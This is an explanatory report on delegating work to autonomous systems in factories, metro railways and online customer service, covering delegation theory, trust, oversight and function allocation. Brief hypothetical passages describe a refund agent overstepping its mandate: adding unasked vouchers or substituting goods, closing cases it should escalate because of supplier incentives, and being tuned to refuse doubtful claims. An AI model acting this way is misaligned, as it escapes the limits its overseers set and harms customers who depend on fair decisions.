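# Delegating work to autonomous systems in factories, railways and customer service: trust, responsibility and the skills of human overseers

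## What it means to delegate work to an autonomous system

Delegating work to an autonomous system means giving a machine or program a task and some authority over how to do it, while still depending on the result. Factories, railways and customer service departments all do this, using very different systems. The people who stay on set goals, watch the system, step in when something goes wrong and answer for the outcome, instead of doing the work themselves.

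A factory might use a mobile robot to carry components from the store to the assembly line, a job that a worker with a trolley used to do. The robot plans a route, slows down for people in the aisle and stops at the right station. Someone still has to decide which parts the line needs, move any pallet that blocks the aisle and restart the robot after a fault. If the line runs out of screws, the production manager has to explain why.

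On a metro line, Automatic Train Operation (ATO) accelerates, runs and brakes the train between stations, while a separate protection system enforces safety limits. In one common arrangement, a driver stays in the cab, closes the doors, presses a start button, watches the track and drives by hand if the ATO fails. Other lines run with nobody in the cab, and control-room staff take on part of that work.

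Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that a lamp arrived broken. The shop uses an AI agent, here meaning a program that can operate the shop's software as well as write replies. The agent looks up the order, checks the complaint against the refund policy and refunds the customer. Staff set the largest sum it may pay without asking, handle claims above that limit and review a sample of the rest.

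The shop has handed over the judgement of whether a complaint is credible, the railway has handed over a skilled driving task, and the factory has handed over some carrying and route-finding. The work left to people is much more similar in all three: they choose the goal, handle exceptions and deal with anyone unhappy with the result.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is a broader term than autonomy. Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025) repeat the standard definition in their textbook chapter *Automation*: a device or system that performs all or part of a function that a human operator previously performed or could conceivably perform. This covers both a thermostat and a software agent that handles refunds.

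Autonomy is a narrower term than automation and harder to define. *Robots and humans as co-workers?* (Moniz, 2013) quotes a US Department of Defense definition that distinguishes automatic from autonomous systems by who sets the path. An automatic system follows a path set for it and corrects small disturbances, but cannot work out a path from a goal. An autonomous system directs itself towards a goal, under rules that govern its behaviour. By this definition, a factory vehicle that follows a painted line is automatic, while a robot that receives a destination and finds its own way there is autonomous. Automatic train operation (ATO) falls between the two, because the rails and the timetable fix nearly everything and the system decides little more than when to speed up, coast and brake.

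Such in-between cases are normal, so it makes sense to treat the difference between automation and autonomy as one of degree. An engineer can let the line-following vehicle choose its speed, then its route, then the order of its deliveries, and no single change marks the point where automation becomes autonomy. The human's share of the decisions also varies by degree. Hornbæk and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale that runs from a person making every decision, through a computer that acts once a person approves, to a computer that acts and ignores the person. One system can occupy several steps at once. The refund agent, for example, pays small sums and reports them afterwards, but waits for approval on large ones. It therefore makes more sense to ask how autonomous a system is at a given task, under given conditions, than whether it is autonomous.

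In this report, an autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions towards a set goal, within set limits, without a command for each step. This does not make it independent of people. A US defence report quoted by Moniz holds that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level, and that designers build limits into the software. Moniz accepts this for manufacturing but reasonably adds that the meaning of "supervision" then needs a much closer look.

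### The task, the means and the answering for it

*Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) presents a theory of delegation for software agents that applies equally well to people. In this theory, one party delegates when it has a goal, needs or would like another party's action to reach it, and builds that action into its own plan. It delegates both an action and the result the action should produce. Delegating an action therefore includes delegating some result of it, and delegating a result includes delegating at least one action, possibly without knowing which. For example, a manager who asks for screws at station 6 has also delegated a drive through the building, even if she never thinks about the route.

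In a very broad sense, delegation includes relying on someone who doesn't know they are being relied on. Castelfranchi (2009), in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, contrasts this with the narrower sense used in organisations, in which the delegator also passes on powers, resources and, above all, some responsibility or duty. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, apply the narrower sense to AI agents. They argue that delegation involves more than splitting a job into parts, because it also assigns authority and responsibility and so raises the question of who is accountable.

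In the refund case, the task is to settle the complaint. The authority over means is the permission to pay up to, say, 50 euros without asking. Accountability is the duty to explain the outcome and put it right, and it stays with the shop. Each of these can change without the others. If the shop raises the limit to 500 euros, the system has more authority, but its task is the same and the shop is still accountable to the customer. Much of the confusion about delegation comes from treating a change in one as a change in all three.

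*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" to limit a system's authority over how it does its work. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the meaning of the request, the evidence supports it, the procedure allows it, and the institution has authorised it. The system acts when inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must either escalate (pass the case to a person) or do nothing when outside. Since a program reading a customer's message can only estimate whether these conditions hold, the paper adds a probabilistic version that sets a minimum probability of meeting all four. This minimum never falls, and may rise, as the action becomes more serious. For example, a shop could require far more certainty before a 2,000-euro refund than before a 20-euro one. Estimating the probability is the hard part, because a program that is confident but wrong about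 the evidence will place a bad refund inside the envelope.

Accountability differs from the other two because whoever hands over a task remains accountable for it. Mateescu (2026) writes in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI* that delegation in organisations redistributes responsibility but does not remove it. Norman and Reed (2009) formalise this idea in *A Logic of Delegation*, where they distinguish responsibility for achieving a state of affairs from responsibility for carrying out an action. In their logic, if one party, x, is responsible for another party, y, being responsible for an action, then both x and y are responsible for the action. The inference that x is responsible rests on an old legal maxim that whoever acts through another has acted himself.

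Norman and Reed acknowledge that the rival theory of Belnap and Perloff rules out that step. It treats the choices of different agents as independent, so one agent can never strictly bring it about that another brings something about. For robots and refund programs, the conclusion about y is the awkward one, because a robot cannot explain itself to a customer or pay damages. The people and firms around it have to answer for it instead.

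### Kinds of delegation

Delegations differ in how much the two parties have agreed. *Delegation and mental states*, a 2006 talk from the same research circle, lists three kinds: weak, mild and strict.

In weak delegation, the delegator exploits what the other party will do anyway, without any agreement, request or influence. For example, an assembly worker notices that the robot fills the screw rack on every round, so she stops fetching screws. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish her trust in the robot from her decision to rely on it. Her trust, or "potential for relying on" the robot, consists of wanting the screws, believing the robot can and will bring them in time, and preferring that to walking to the store. She has decided to rely on the robot only when she makes its delivery part of her plan and gives up fetching screws herself.

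In mild delegation, the delegator induces the other party to act, still without an agreement. The same worker learns that an empty crate on the sensor plate brings the robot round early, so she puts one there. The closest formal treatment is "active delegation" in *Delegation and mental states* (Lorini, Troquard and colleagues, 2007), where the delegator believes that the other party will not do the task unless she intervenes. In passive delegation, she expects that it may happen without her, and waits. The 2006 talk illustrated the difference with a shared flat, where Gabriela can either expect her flatmate to clean the bathroom or make her do it.

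Strict delegation rests on an explicit agreement in which the party taking on the task knows that the other is relying on it, accepts, and commits to delivering. A factory that contracts with a logistics firm for forty deliveries an hour has delegated strictly. It is doubtful that the factory can delegate strictly to the robot, since the definition requires mutual beliefs and a social commitment, and a fleet-management program that replies "order accepted" has neither in any ordinary sense. Falcone and Castelfranchi allow a delegate without a mind only at the basic, one-sided level. In practice, the strict agreement is usually with the supplier or the department that runs the machine. The worker on the floor delegates weakly or mildly to the machine itself, and may depend on it all day without being party to any agreement about it.

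Delegation also varies in how much of the task the delegator specifies. It is closed when she specifies everything, as in "take crate 12 to station 6 by the north aisle". It is open when she names a result and leaves the means to the other party, as in "keep station 6 supplied". Falcone and Castelfranchi describe another form of openness, in which the agent must decide whether to act at all. Much of the discretion in customer service is of this kind. Even a rule as specific as "refund the customer if the lamp arrived broken" leaves the agent to establish, from a message and perhaps a photograph, whether the condition holds.

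People delegate openly because they lack local, up-to-date knowledge, such as which aisle is blocked at this moment, and so cannot write it into the instruction beforehand. Falcone and Castelfranchi hold that delegating to an autonomous agent always involves some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions. They also warn that the more an agent can solve problems by itself, the less passively obedient it is, and the more likely the result is to differ from what the delegator had in mind. A refund agent might add a discount voucher nobody asked for, which they call overhelp, or send a new lamp instead of the money, which they call critical help. Either may please the customer, but the shop may not have known it was delegating these decisions.

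### From operator to overseer

Somebody also has to check whether the work has succeeded, and the delegator can delegate that task too. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the delegator keeps the check, gives it to the party doing the work, gives it to a third party, or omits it. The driver in the ATO cab keeps the check. The shop that samples refunds checks some of them itself and leaves the others unchecked, unless another program reads them.

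Engineers use the term supervisory control for arrangements in which people keep a checking role. A computer closes the control loop by repeatedly measuring the state of the process, comparing it with the goal and correcting the difference. One or more people set the goals, receive information from the computer and intervene from time to time. The arrangement usually takes one of two forms. In one, the process runs continuously and a person adjusts it when that seems necessary, as with the refund agent. In the other, the machine receives an instruction, carries it out, reports back and waits for the next, which is roughly how a driver and an ATO system work from station to station.

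Delegation appeals to engineers because they don't have to automate everything. The machine makes the fast, regular corrections, and a person handles the problems the designers could not solve. Critics of automation have long pointed out that this leaves the person with an odd job, since it includes the hardest moments. The overseer's job is to watch the delegated task and correct, stop or take it over when needed. While an operator controls the process directly and feels it change, an overseer learns about it from a screen, an alarm or a report.

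Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. In the three examples here, the driver watches the track all the time, the shop reviews a sample every week, and the factory technician comes when the robot raises an alarm. Tomašev and colleagues also treat reversibility, the extent to which someone can undo an action, as a reason for stricter or looser control. For example, a shop can correct a wrong refund at some expense, but nobody can undo a train movement that has injured someone.

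### The vocabulary of trust

Delegation would save no work if the overseer checked everything the system did, so she has to leave some of it unchecked. The trustor is the person who depends on another party and can be harmed if that party fails. The trustee is the party she depends on, here an automated system and often the people and firms behind it. Trust is her willingness to be vulnerable to the trustee's actions because she expects it to do what matters. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act without checking or overriding it, whatever she feels about it. Trustworthiness means the properties of the trustee that justify trusting it. Trust calibration is how closely her trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand.

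The most useful distinction is between trusting a system and relying on it. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) point out that trust comes in degrees, while the decision to delegate is yes or no. How much trust is enough depends partly on how much risk the person will accept. Two dispatchers with the same opinion of a robot can therefore make different decisions about delegating work to it.

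Recent evidence suggests that people usually delegate more to a system when they trust it more, but not always. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants rated their trust in an AI system's responses and stated how much control they would hand over. When participants' trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher (95% confidence interval 7 to 31). Yet some participants trusted the system highly and kept their oversight, while others delegated fully despite low trust. The study measured intended delegation, so it cannot establish what the same people would do at work under a heavy caseload. It does give a reason not to infer trust from behaviour, since a clerk who approves every refund may think highly of the agent or may just have no time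 to check.

### The order of the decisions

Before an organisation chooses which tasks to delegate and how far, it has to establish who will depend on the system and which people and firms behind it they will depend on. It then hands over the work, which happens differently in factories, railways and contact centres. Once the system is running, its users have to match their trust to its performance, and its overseers have to supervise it and take back control when it fails. Someone must be accountable for the outcome, and the organisation must maintain the skills that oversight requires over the years. The order is not strict, because later discoveries can make the organisation revisit earlier choices. For example, a railway that finds its drivers can no longer drive well by hand has lost the fallback it was relying on when it chose what to automate.

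## Who trusts whom, and for what

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) point out in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" With an automated system, it is also unclear who or what "them" refers to. A person who says she trusts an automated refund agent may mean the program, the company that sold it or the colleague who set it up.

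Suppose the team leader who oversees the online shop's refund agent has checked every refund for three months and found few mistakes. She now has to decide whether to let refunds of up to 50 euros go out unchecked. Three accounts of trust help explain what goes into that decision.

### What trust consists of

Mayer and colleagues, writing about one person's trust in another at work, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. Trust depends on how the trustor sees the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a specific domain, so a firm may trust a technical specialist with an analysis but not with a call to an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles the trustor finds acceptable. A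 company that consistently pursues profit at all costs therefore lacks integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle.

The trustor also has a general propensity to trust, which matters most when she knows nothing about the other party. She acts on her trust if it is greater than the perceived risk, meaning the gains and losses at stake apart from her opinion of the trustee. The result changes her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, and she uses that revised view in her next decision.

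If the team leader had a new clerk, Paul, instead of a refund agent, she would ask whether he can judge a complaint, whether he would warn her about a mistake that could get her into trouble, and whether he follows the refund policy when nobody is looking. She might let him settle 20-euro claims alone and still check the 500-euro ones without thinking less of him, because only the risk has changed. Mayer and colleagues note that strong controls can hold back the growth of trust, since people attribute good conduct to the controls. A clean record over three months of checked refunds would show only how Paul behaves when he knows that she checks them. The 1995 article presents these ideas as six propositions for others to test, drawn from earlier research, and reports no new data.

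Benevolence and integrity are hard to apply when the trusted party is a program rather than a person. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automated systems, adapts the terms. Ability becomes performance, which covers what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, which covers how the automation works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, which covers why the designers built the automation and whether people are using it as intended.

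For the team leader, performance is the share of mistakes among the refunds she has checked. Process is whether the agent compares the customer's photograph with the order or mostly reacts to how upset the customer sounds. Purpose includes what the supplier wanted the agent to achieve. If the shop pays the supplier for every complaint the agent closes without staff, the supplier gains when the agent closes cases it should escalate. The team leader can calculate the error rate from her own records, but she needs the supplier to explain how the agent treats photographs, and she may never have seen the contract that sets out how the supplier is paid.

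People fill such gaps by inference. They see good results and assume the method is sound, or they know what the designers intended and assume the results will follow. Lee and See argue that trust with only one basis is fragile, as with the refund agent. The team leader can't predict from its error rate for lamps what will happen when the shop starts selling sofas. If she also knew that the agent recognises damage by comparing photographs with pictures of broken lamps, she would expect trouble.

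Castelfranchi and Falcone describe trust as a structure of the trustor's beliefs and goals, and object to reducing it to the probability that the trustee will deliver. Suppose the team leader expects the agent to get 95 refunds in 100 right. She may doubt its competence because she believes it sometimes misjudges damage. Or she may believe that it judges damage well but doubt its predictability, because it behaves differently after each of the supplier's updates. Her estimate is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. If she doubts its competence, she can restrict it to products it handles well, whereas if she doubts its predictability, she needs notice of every update and a period of closer checking afterwards.

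They distinguish trusting a system from deciding to rely on it. In their later work, as *Trust and AI weight* (2025) summarises it, trust starts as an evaluation of the other party, develops into a decision to rely on that party, and then becomes the act of delegating.

*Trust and AI weight* tested part of this sequence on managers. In a survey of 111 managers about recruitment, those who trusted AI more also gave its judgement more weight in the decision, and their willingness to work with it accounted for the link. A second survey asked 210 managers about performance reviews. Trust was less closely linked to willingness to collaborate among managers who saw the AI as having more free will, meaning that it could set and change its own aims. The managers were responding to scenarios, so the surveys are better evidence of attitudes and intentions than of what managers delegate at work. They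 do suggest that making a system seem more like a person with a will of its own can weaken the link between trusting it and being willing to work with it.

### Trusting a machine or relying on it

All three accounts use the word "trust", but whether it properly applies to machines is disputed. Mayer and colleagues use it only where the trustor sees the trustee as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but doesn't trust the weather, because there is no other party to whom he makes himself vulnerable. They also deny that predictability amounts to trust. A boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, and his staff therefore keep bad news from him.

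Philosophers similarly distinguish trust from reliance. *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) gives the example of a shelf, which we rely on to hold books but would find it odd to say we trust. Full trust seems to require a trustee that has attitudes towards what it does and could apologise for letting us down. Devitt writes that autonomous systems don't care about people or wish to protect their own reputations, so, like the shelf, they can be relied on but not fully trusted. On this view, the team leader who says she trusts the refund agent means only that she expects it to work.

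One reply is that the customer is trusting the people behind the machine. Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but point out that its designers built theirs into it. Devitt suggests that we might ask for integrity from the engineers, designers and company representatives instead of from the system. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes a contractual form of trust, in which the trustor believes that the trustee will keep to a particular agreement. Where the trustee is an AI system, the obligation to keep the agreement falls on the developer, so a wronged customer has somebody who can apologise and pay.

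The farmer example shows the limit of this reply. Mayer and colleagues reject the suggestion that he trusts the meteorologists, because they only supply forecasts and do not control the weather. By the same reasoning, trusting a machine can mean trusting the people behind it only to the extent that they control what it does. A supplier that writes explicit refund rules has a great deal of control, but one that builds its agent on another company's language model has less and may be unable to explain why the agent refused a particular claim. Tielman and colleagues list as an open problem whether researchers can separate people's trust in an AI system from their trust in its developers, or in the manager who brought it into the team.

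The other reply is that a functional kind of trust is enough. Castelfranchi and Falcone, in the handbook chapter *Trust*, hold that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people. Devitt gives the example of a sailor who depends on a compass to point north and may lose her ship if it doesn't. If she lands on the wrong shore and wonders whether she should trust the compass, people will understand what she means. Devitt's other example is a rescue dog that digs through an avalanche although it has never seen one. Devitt treats such adaptability as a higher-order form of reliability, which makes reliability a richer idea than the example of a shelf suggests. Followers of Castelfranchi and Falcone disagree about what can be trusted, however. *Trust and AI weight* takes their theory to allow trust only between agents that can form goals and beliefs.

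Functional trust seems sufficient for the team leader's daily decision, since she only needs to know whether the next refund is likely to be right. It is not sufficient for a customer whose claim the agent has wrongly refused. She wants an explanation and a refund from someone who owes her both, so she has to trust the shop. Who is legally required to pay is a separate question.

Whether a failure is one of competence or integrity affects what an organisation should do afterwards. Devitt cites research on trust between people in which a single failure of integrity could destroy trust, whereas a single incompetent act did not. People also tend to generalise from a lapse of integrity to the whole relationship, but limit a judgement of incompetence to the task concerned. If the refund agent misreads a blurred photograph, the shop can correct the refund, improve the image recognition and keep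 most of its customers' goodwill. If customers learn that the supplier tuned the agent to refuse doubtful claims, better image recognition won't help, and they may start to question the shop's prices and guarantees too.

Managers can't assume from high usage figures that customers trust a system. Devitt observes that people accept privacy policies they find unreasonable because they want the service that comes with them. Similarly, thousands of customers may use a shop's chat window only because they can't find a telephone number.

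### Human and artificial partners

Lee and See report an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) that tested whether people treat machines and colleagues differently. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could delegate to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases.

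Participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they thought the partner was a machine. When they thought it was a person, those who believed others saw them as untrustworthy were also more likely to hand over the pump, but this belief made no difference with the machine. The controller was identical in both cases, so the difference must have come from what participants believed about their partner. One explanation is that people feel they share responsibility with a colleague but not with a machine. This gives the philosophers' distinction some support as a description of how people behave, regardless of how the word "trust" should be used.

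Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, studied first impressions by asking 127 people, three quarters of them students, to imagine belonging to a five-person team organising a book launch and tour. In the scenario, the team's data analyst left and a replacement called Dawn joined. Dawn was an AI for 59 participants and a human for 68. Apart from the words identifying Dawn as an AI, both groups read the same profile, which praised Dawn's accurate predictions and reliable work.

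| Measure (scale from 1 to 5) | AI teammate | Human teammate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived trustworthiness | 3.75 | 4.02 | Significant (p = 0.011) |
| Affective trust: faith in the other's good intentions | 3.58 | 4.02 | Significant (p < 0.01) |
| Cognitive trust: confidence in the other's ability and reliability | 4.24 | 4.28 | Not significant (p = 0.767) |

In Lee and See's terms, participants seem to have given information about performance equal weight for both versions of Dawn, but they were less willing to believe that the AI had good intentions. The differences were modest, and even the AI scored well above the middle of the scale.

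Georganta and Ulfert also found no difference in trust behaviours, but this is weak evidence that there is none. Participants chose how the team should divide its work and respond to a change of plan. Letting a supervisor assign the tasks counted as low trust and deciding together as high trust. The average score was 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 4, so most people chose the low-trust options whichever Dawn they had, which left little room for a difference to appear. The choices also had little to do with whether anyone would check Dawn's analysis. Participants only imagined working with Dawn in an office, so the study can't show how their impressions would change after a month of good or bad predictions, and its findings may not apply to an assembly worker and a mobile robot.

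### Different trustors of the same system

People other than the team leader also depend on the refund agent, and they stand to lose different things and see different parts of its work.

| Trustor | What they risk | What evidence they see | Whether they can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer (team leader) | Blame for bad refunds and the work of correcting them | The refunds she checks, and alerts | She can check more or settle claims by hand, if she has the staff |
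| The manager who bought it | The budget, and savings already promised to the board | Demonstrations, other buyers' opinions, monthly totals | Yes, but at a rising cost once experienced staff have left |
| The co-worker who takes escalated cases | A harder caseload, angrier customers, perhaps her job | Mainly the cases that the agent could not settle | Hardly, short of changing jobs |
| The customer | The refund, her time and her personal data | One conversation and its result | Only if the shop lets her reach a person, though she can shop elsewhere next time |
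| The regulator | Harm to the public that it failed to prevent, and its own credibility | Complaints, audits and the company's documents | It cannot walk away, but may be able to restrict the system |

The co-worker and the manager can reach opposite opinions of the agent without either being careless. The co-worker spends her day on the agent's failures, while the manager sees a monthly total in which those failures are a small percentage. Both also hear other people's opinions of it, which can outweigh their own experience. Lee and See describe a study in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms cancelled out this effect. The manager can get a fairer picture by comparing the co-worker's cases with a random sample of the refunds nobody complained about.

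The risks people face, and their ability to avoid them, differ between sectors. An assembly worker beside a mobile robot risks injury, but she sees it pass many times a day and can step out of its way. A passenger on a driverless metro also risks injury, but she sees almost nothing of how the system works and can't get off between stations. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. This definition fits the passenger and the customer poorly, because people who had no say in the choice of system are vulnerable even if they are unwilling.

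Most research on trust in AI concerns the people who operate it. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) instead reports interviews with seven practitioners who develop or manage AI systems and seven people who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions. Of those seven, five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. Both groups agreed that trust involves risk and an expectation of benefit. Some interviewees added that the task must be complex, because a person who can easily check the answer doesn't need to trust the system.

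Both groups also often talked about the people around the system. Practitioners said that users trust a system more if they trust the team that built it or hear good reports from other users. One job applicant linked trust in the system to trust in the people who used it, and said they should at least tell applicants about it. Vereschak and colleagues conclude that such relationships influence trust more than the system's features do. Fourteen interviews, with people recruited partly through friends and colleagues, are too few to establish which influence is stronger. But the interviewees themselves brought up the idea that trust in a system involves trust in the people who build and use it, so it is not only a philosophers' construction.

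The groups disagreed about three remedies that companies often propose:

- **Explanations.** Some practitioners thought that explaining a recommendation helps people judge it, though others doubted that lay people could follow the explanations. The people affected were mostly sceptical. One remarked that anyone with time to study the explanations could have made the decision without the AI.
- **Education.** Practitioners wanted the public to understand AI better in general. Those affected wanted to know about the particular system that had judged them, and what they could do about it.
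- **Interaction.** Practitioners saw it as a way for users to explore a recommendation. Those affected wanted to negotiate and point out what the system had missed, and some felt that it had simply filtered them out.

The disagreement makes sense given the positions in the table. An overseer can use an explanation because she can overrule the system, but a rejected applicant or a customer refused a refund can use one only if somebody will hear an objection. This evidence comes mostly from hiring. A customer with a broken lamp has less at stake than a job applicant, but she has the same reason to prefer an appeal to an explanation.

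Certification might help those who can't inspect a system themselves. Several interviewees on both sides thought it would increase their trust, but five of the seven people affected by decisions said this depends on who issues the certificate. The customer then has to trust the certifier instead of the shop, and the certifier relies on documents and tests that the supplier may have provided. Vereschak and colleagues did not interview regulators, so their study doesn't show what evidence would satisfy the people who have to approve or restrict such systems.

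One interviewee objected to mixing people and machines in decisions at all. This person argued that you know what to expect when a machine decides alone, but when a human is also involved, nobody has defined the human's role or said whose judgement comes first. A shop that lets its agent settle some refunds and escalate others creates this kind of mixture, and its customers will want to know who is deciding their case.

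## Choosing which tasks to hand over and how far

A shop has to divide the work between its staff and its refund agent before it can tell customers who is deciding their case. Engineers call this division of work function allocation, where a function is anything the whole system must do, such as reading a complaint or paying out money. Psychologists and engineers have been proposing methods for it since 1951, and most of the later methods began as criticisms of earlier ones.

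### Comparing people with machines

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air navigation and traffic control. It included eleven statements comparing people with "present-day machines". De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint them in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. Slightly shortened, they are:

| People are better at | Machines are better at |
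|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
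| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who followed the list literally would give each function to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. In the factory, the robot would carry the crates, and a person would work out what to do about a pallet that has collapsed across the aisle.

Several of the entries are now out of date. A refund agent that compares a customer's photograph with the order is perceiving a pattern and exercising a kind of judgement, and a database can store more orders than any clerk can remember. Fitts's group expected something like this, and said nobody could foresee what engineers would build. They also urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex machines and take over when one breaks down.

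Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". By 1962 he had noticed a paradox in it. If psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a function, they would have a mathematical model of it, and an engineer could presumably build a machine that performed it at least as well. The column of things people do better would then contain only abilities that nobody had yet explained. Another critic, Jordan, concluded in 1963 that machines can replace people to the extent that the two are comparable.

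De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions organisations have already automated. It describes these choices well, since machines mostly do the routine work while operators diagnose and plan. But a manager deciding what to hand over next needs advice, and she can't judge from a description of past choices whether they were wise.

### Automating whatever can be automated

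Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the Fitts report, thought it reasonable to "mechanize everything that can be mechanized", according to the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013). This approach is called the "left-over principle" because people do whatever remains. It is easier to apply than Fitts's list because the designer only has to ask whether a machine can do the job.

At the online shop, the agent would handle order enquiries, address changes and simple refunds. The clerks would be left with suspected frauds, furious customers and parcels that two couriers both deny having. These leftover cases make up the kind of odd job that critics of automation complain about, and nobody has considered what information a clerk would need to do it.

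An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, contrasts this approach with a "complementarity principle", under which people and automation share control and learn from each other. If staff have no idea how their automation works, its designers may have used the left-over principle. The writer's example of complementarity is a team that maintained hundreds of physical machines running thousands of virtual ones. The team wanted to automate repairs, which involved moving the virtual machines off a faulty computer and diagnosing the fault. The writer admits to having applied the principle by accident, which illustrates a weakness of complementarity as a method. It is easier to recognise in a finished system than to follow while designing one.

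### Four stages, each with its own level

Both of these methods tend to give a whole function to either a person or a machine. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The designer then chooses a level of automation for each stage, from none to full.

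Suppose two shops both describe their refunds as half automated. At the first, a program collects the order and the photograph and estimates whether the claim is genuine, then a clerk decides and pays. At the second, a clerk reads the complaint and decides, then a program makes the payment and books the return. If the first shop's program misreads photographs, the clerk will decide on bad evidence and may never find out. If the second shop's program breaks down, refunds will be delayed, but the clerk will know what each customer should receive.

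The second shop still has a problem if its clerks have forgotten how to make a payment by hand. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), thirty people performed a simulated control task at various levels of automation, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the action stage improved performance most while the automation worked, but when it failed, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

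The division of work between people and automation that is best on an ordinary day can be a poor one during a breakdown. How much this matters depends on the work. A shop can probably tolerate an afternoon of slow manual refunds, but a railway that has to move a stranded train has more reason to accept somewhat worse everyday performance in exchange for a better recovery.

A simulation with thirty people is limited evidence for such choices, and the theory may not carry over well to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to an article by Kaber, agree with him that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The four stages are more dependable as a checklist, because a manager using them has to specify which part of "handling refunds" she intends to hand over. The railways' Grades of Automation are coarser because each grade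 covers the operation of the whole train.

### Work that does not divide neatly

In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) reject methods that ask who does what. Such methods assume that a machine can take over one function while the rest of the work stays the same. In practice, people change their skills and routines to fit the machine, so the job is no longer the one the designer divided. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together.

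Parasuraman and colleagues also accept that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it. So the dispute is mainly about whether a designer can first choose which functions to automate and then deal with those changes.

Automatic route setting on railways is a good test, because setting a train's route looks like a separate function. Golightly and Dadashi, in *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, report that signallers need to understand what the software will do and why, and need time to step in if its choice is poor. Without these, signallers have been reluctant to use it, and some have switched it off. If the railway designed the workstation and timetable assuming the software would be running, a signaller who switches it off takes on more work than the job allows for. The software may also consider only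 some of the cues an experienced person would use, and someone then has to correct its solutions.

In a practical reply to Dekker and Woods, De Winter and Dodou cite Lintern's view that nobody who gives up on function allocation can expect to work with engineers. They add that theories of complementarity don't say whether to automate a given function. They have a point, since somebody eventually has to write software for one function and leave another to a clerk. But this shows only that designers have to decide who does what, not that comparing people with machines is a good way to decide.

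Interdependence analysis keeps the list of functions but also records who can help with each one. It is part of a method called coactive design, which Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) adapt in *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function*. A party may be able to perform a function alone, perform it but not with complete reliability, perform only part of it, or not perform it at all. A possible helper may improve efficiency, improve reliability, be essential, or be of no use.

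For the function "judge whether the lamp is broken", the shop might record that the agent can do it but sometimes gets it wrong, and that a clerk can make it more reliable. This tells the designer that the clerk must be able to see the photograph and the agent's reasons, and to change the result before the money goes out, which a plain list of who does what would not show because it would name only the agent.

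Baber and colleagues also consider trust, which they define as a combination of capability, predictability and integrity, where integrity includes respecting the team's goals and its legal and ethical limits. A team member's trust score rises and falls with performance. If the most suitable member for a function has a low score from its teammates, it may be better to choose the next most suitable one, provided that one also stays within the limits. The signallers' experience suggests why, since a capable program does little good if the people around it turn it off.

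The evidence for trust-sensitive allocation is thin so far. Baber and colleagues simulated four software agents exploring a maze, with no human participants, and assigned the ability scores themselves. Adding up such scores can also hide important differences between agents. The "collector" and "neutral" agents both had a total of 9 as performers, but only the collector could gather the tokens in the maze.

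Trust can also be mistaken. If clerks distrust the refund agent because of a rumour about an old version, assigning work according to their trust will keep the worse performer in the job. The shop would do better to investigate when trust is low, and to pass over the better performer only if the distrust persists and is causing trouble.

### What makes a task suitable

The nature of the task matters as well as the abilities of whoever might do it. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of tasks, four of which are especially useful for deciding what to hand over:

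- **Criticality** is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of doing it badly are.
- **Uncertainty** is how unclear the surroundings, the inputs or the chances of success are.
- **Verifiability** is how easily and cheaply someone can check the result.
- **Reversibility**, as before, is how far someone can undo the effects.

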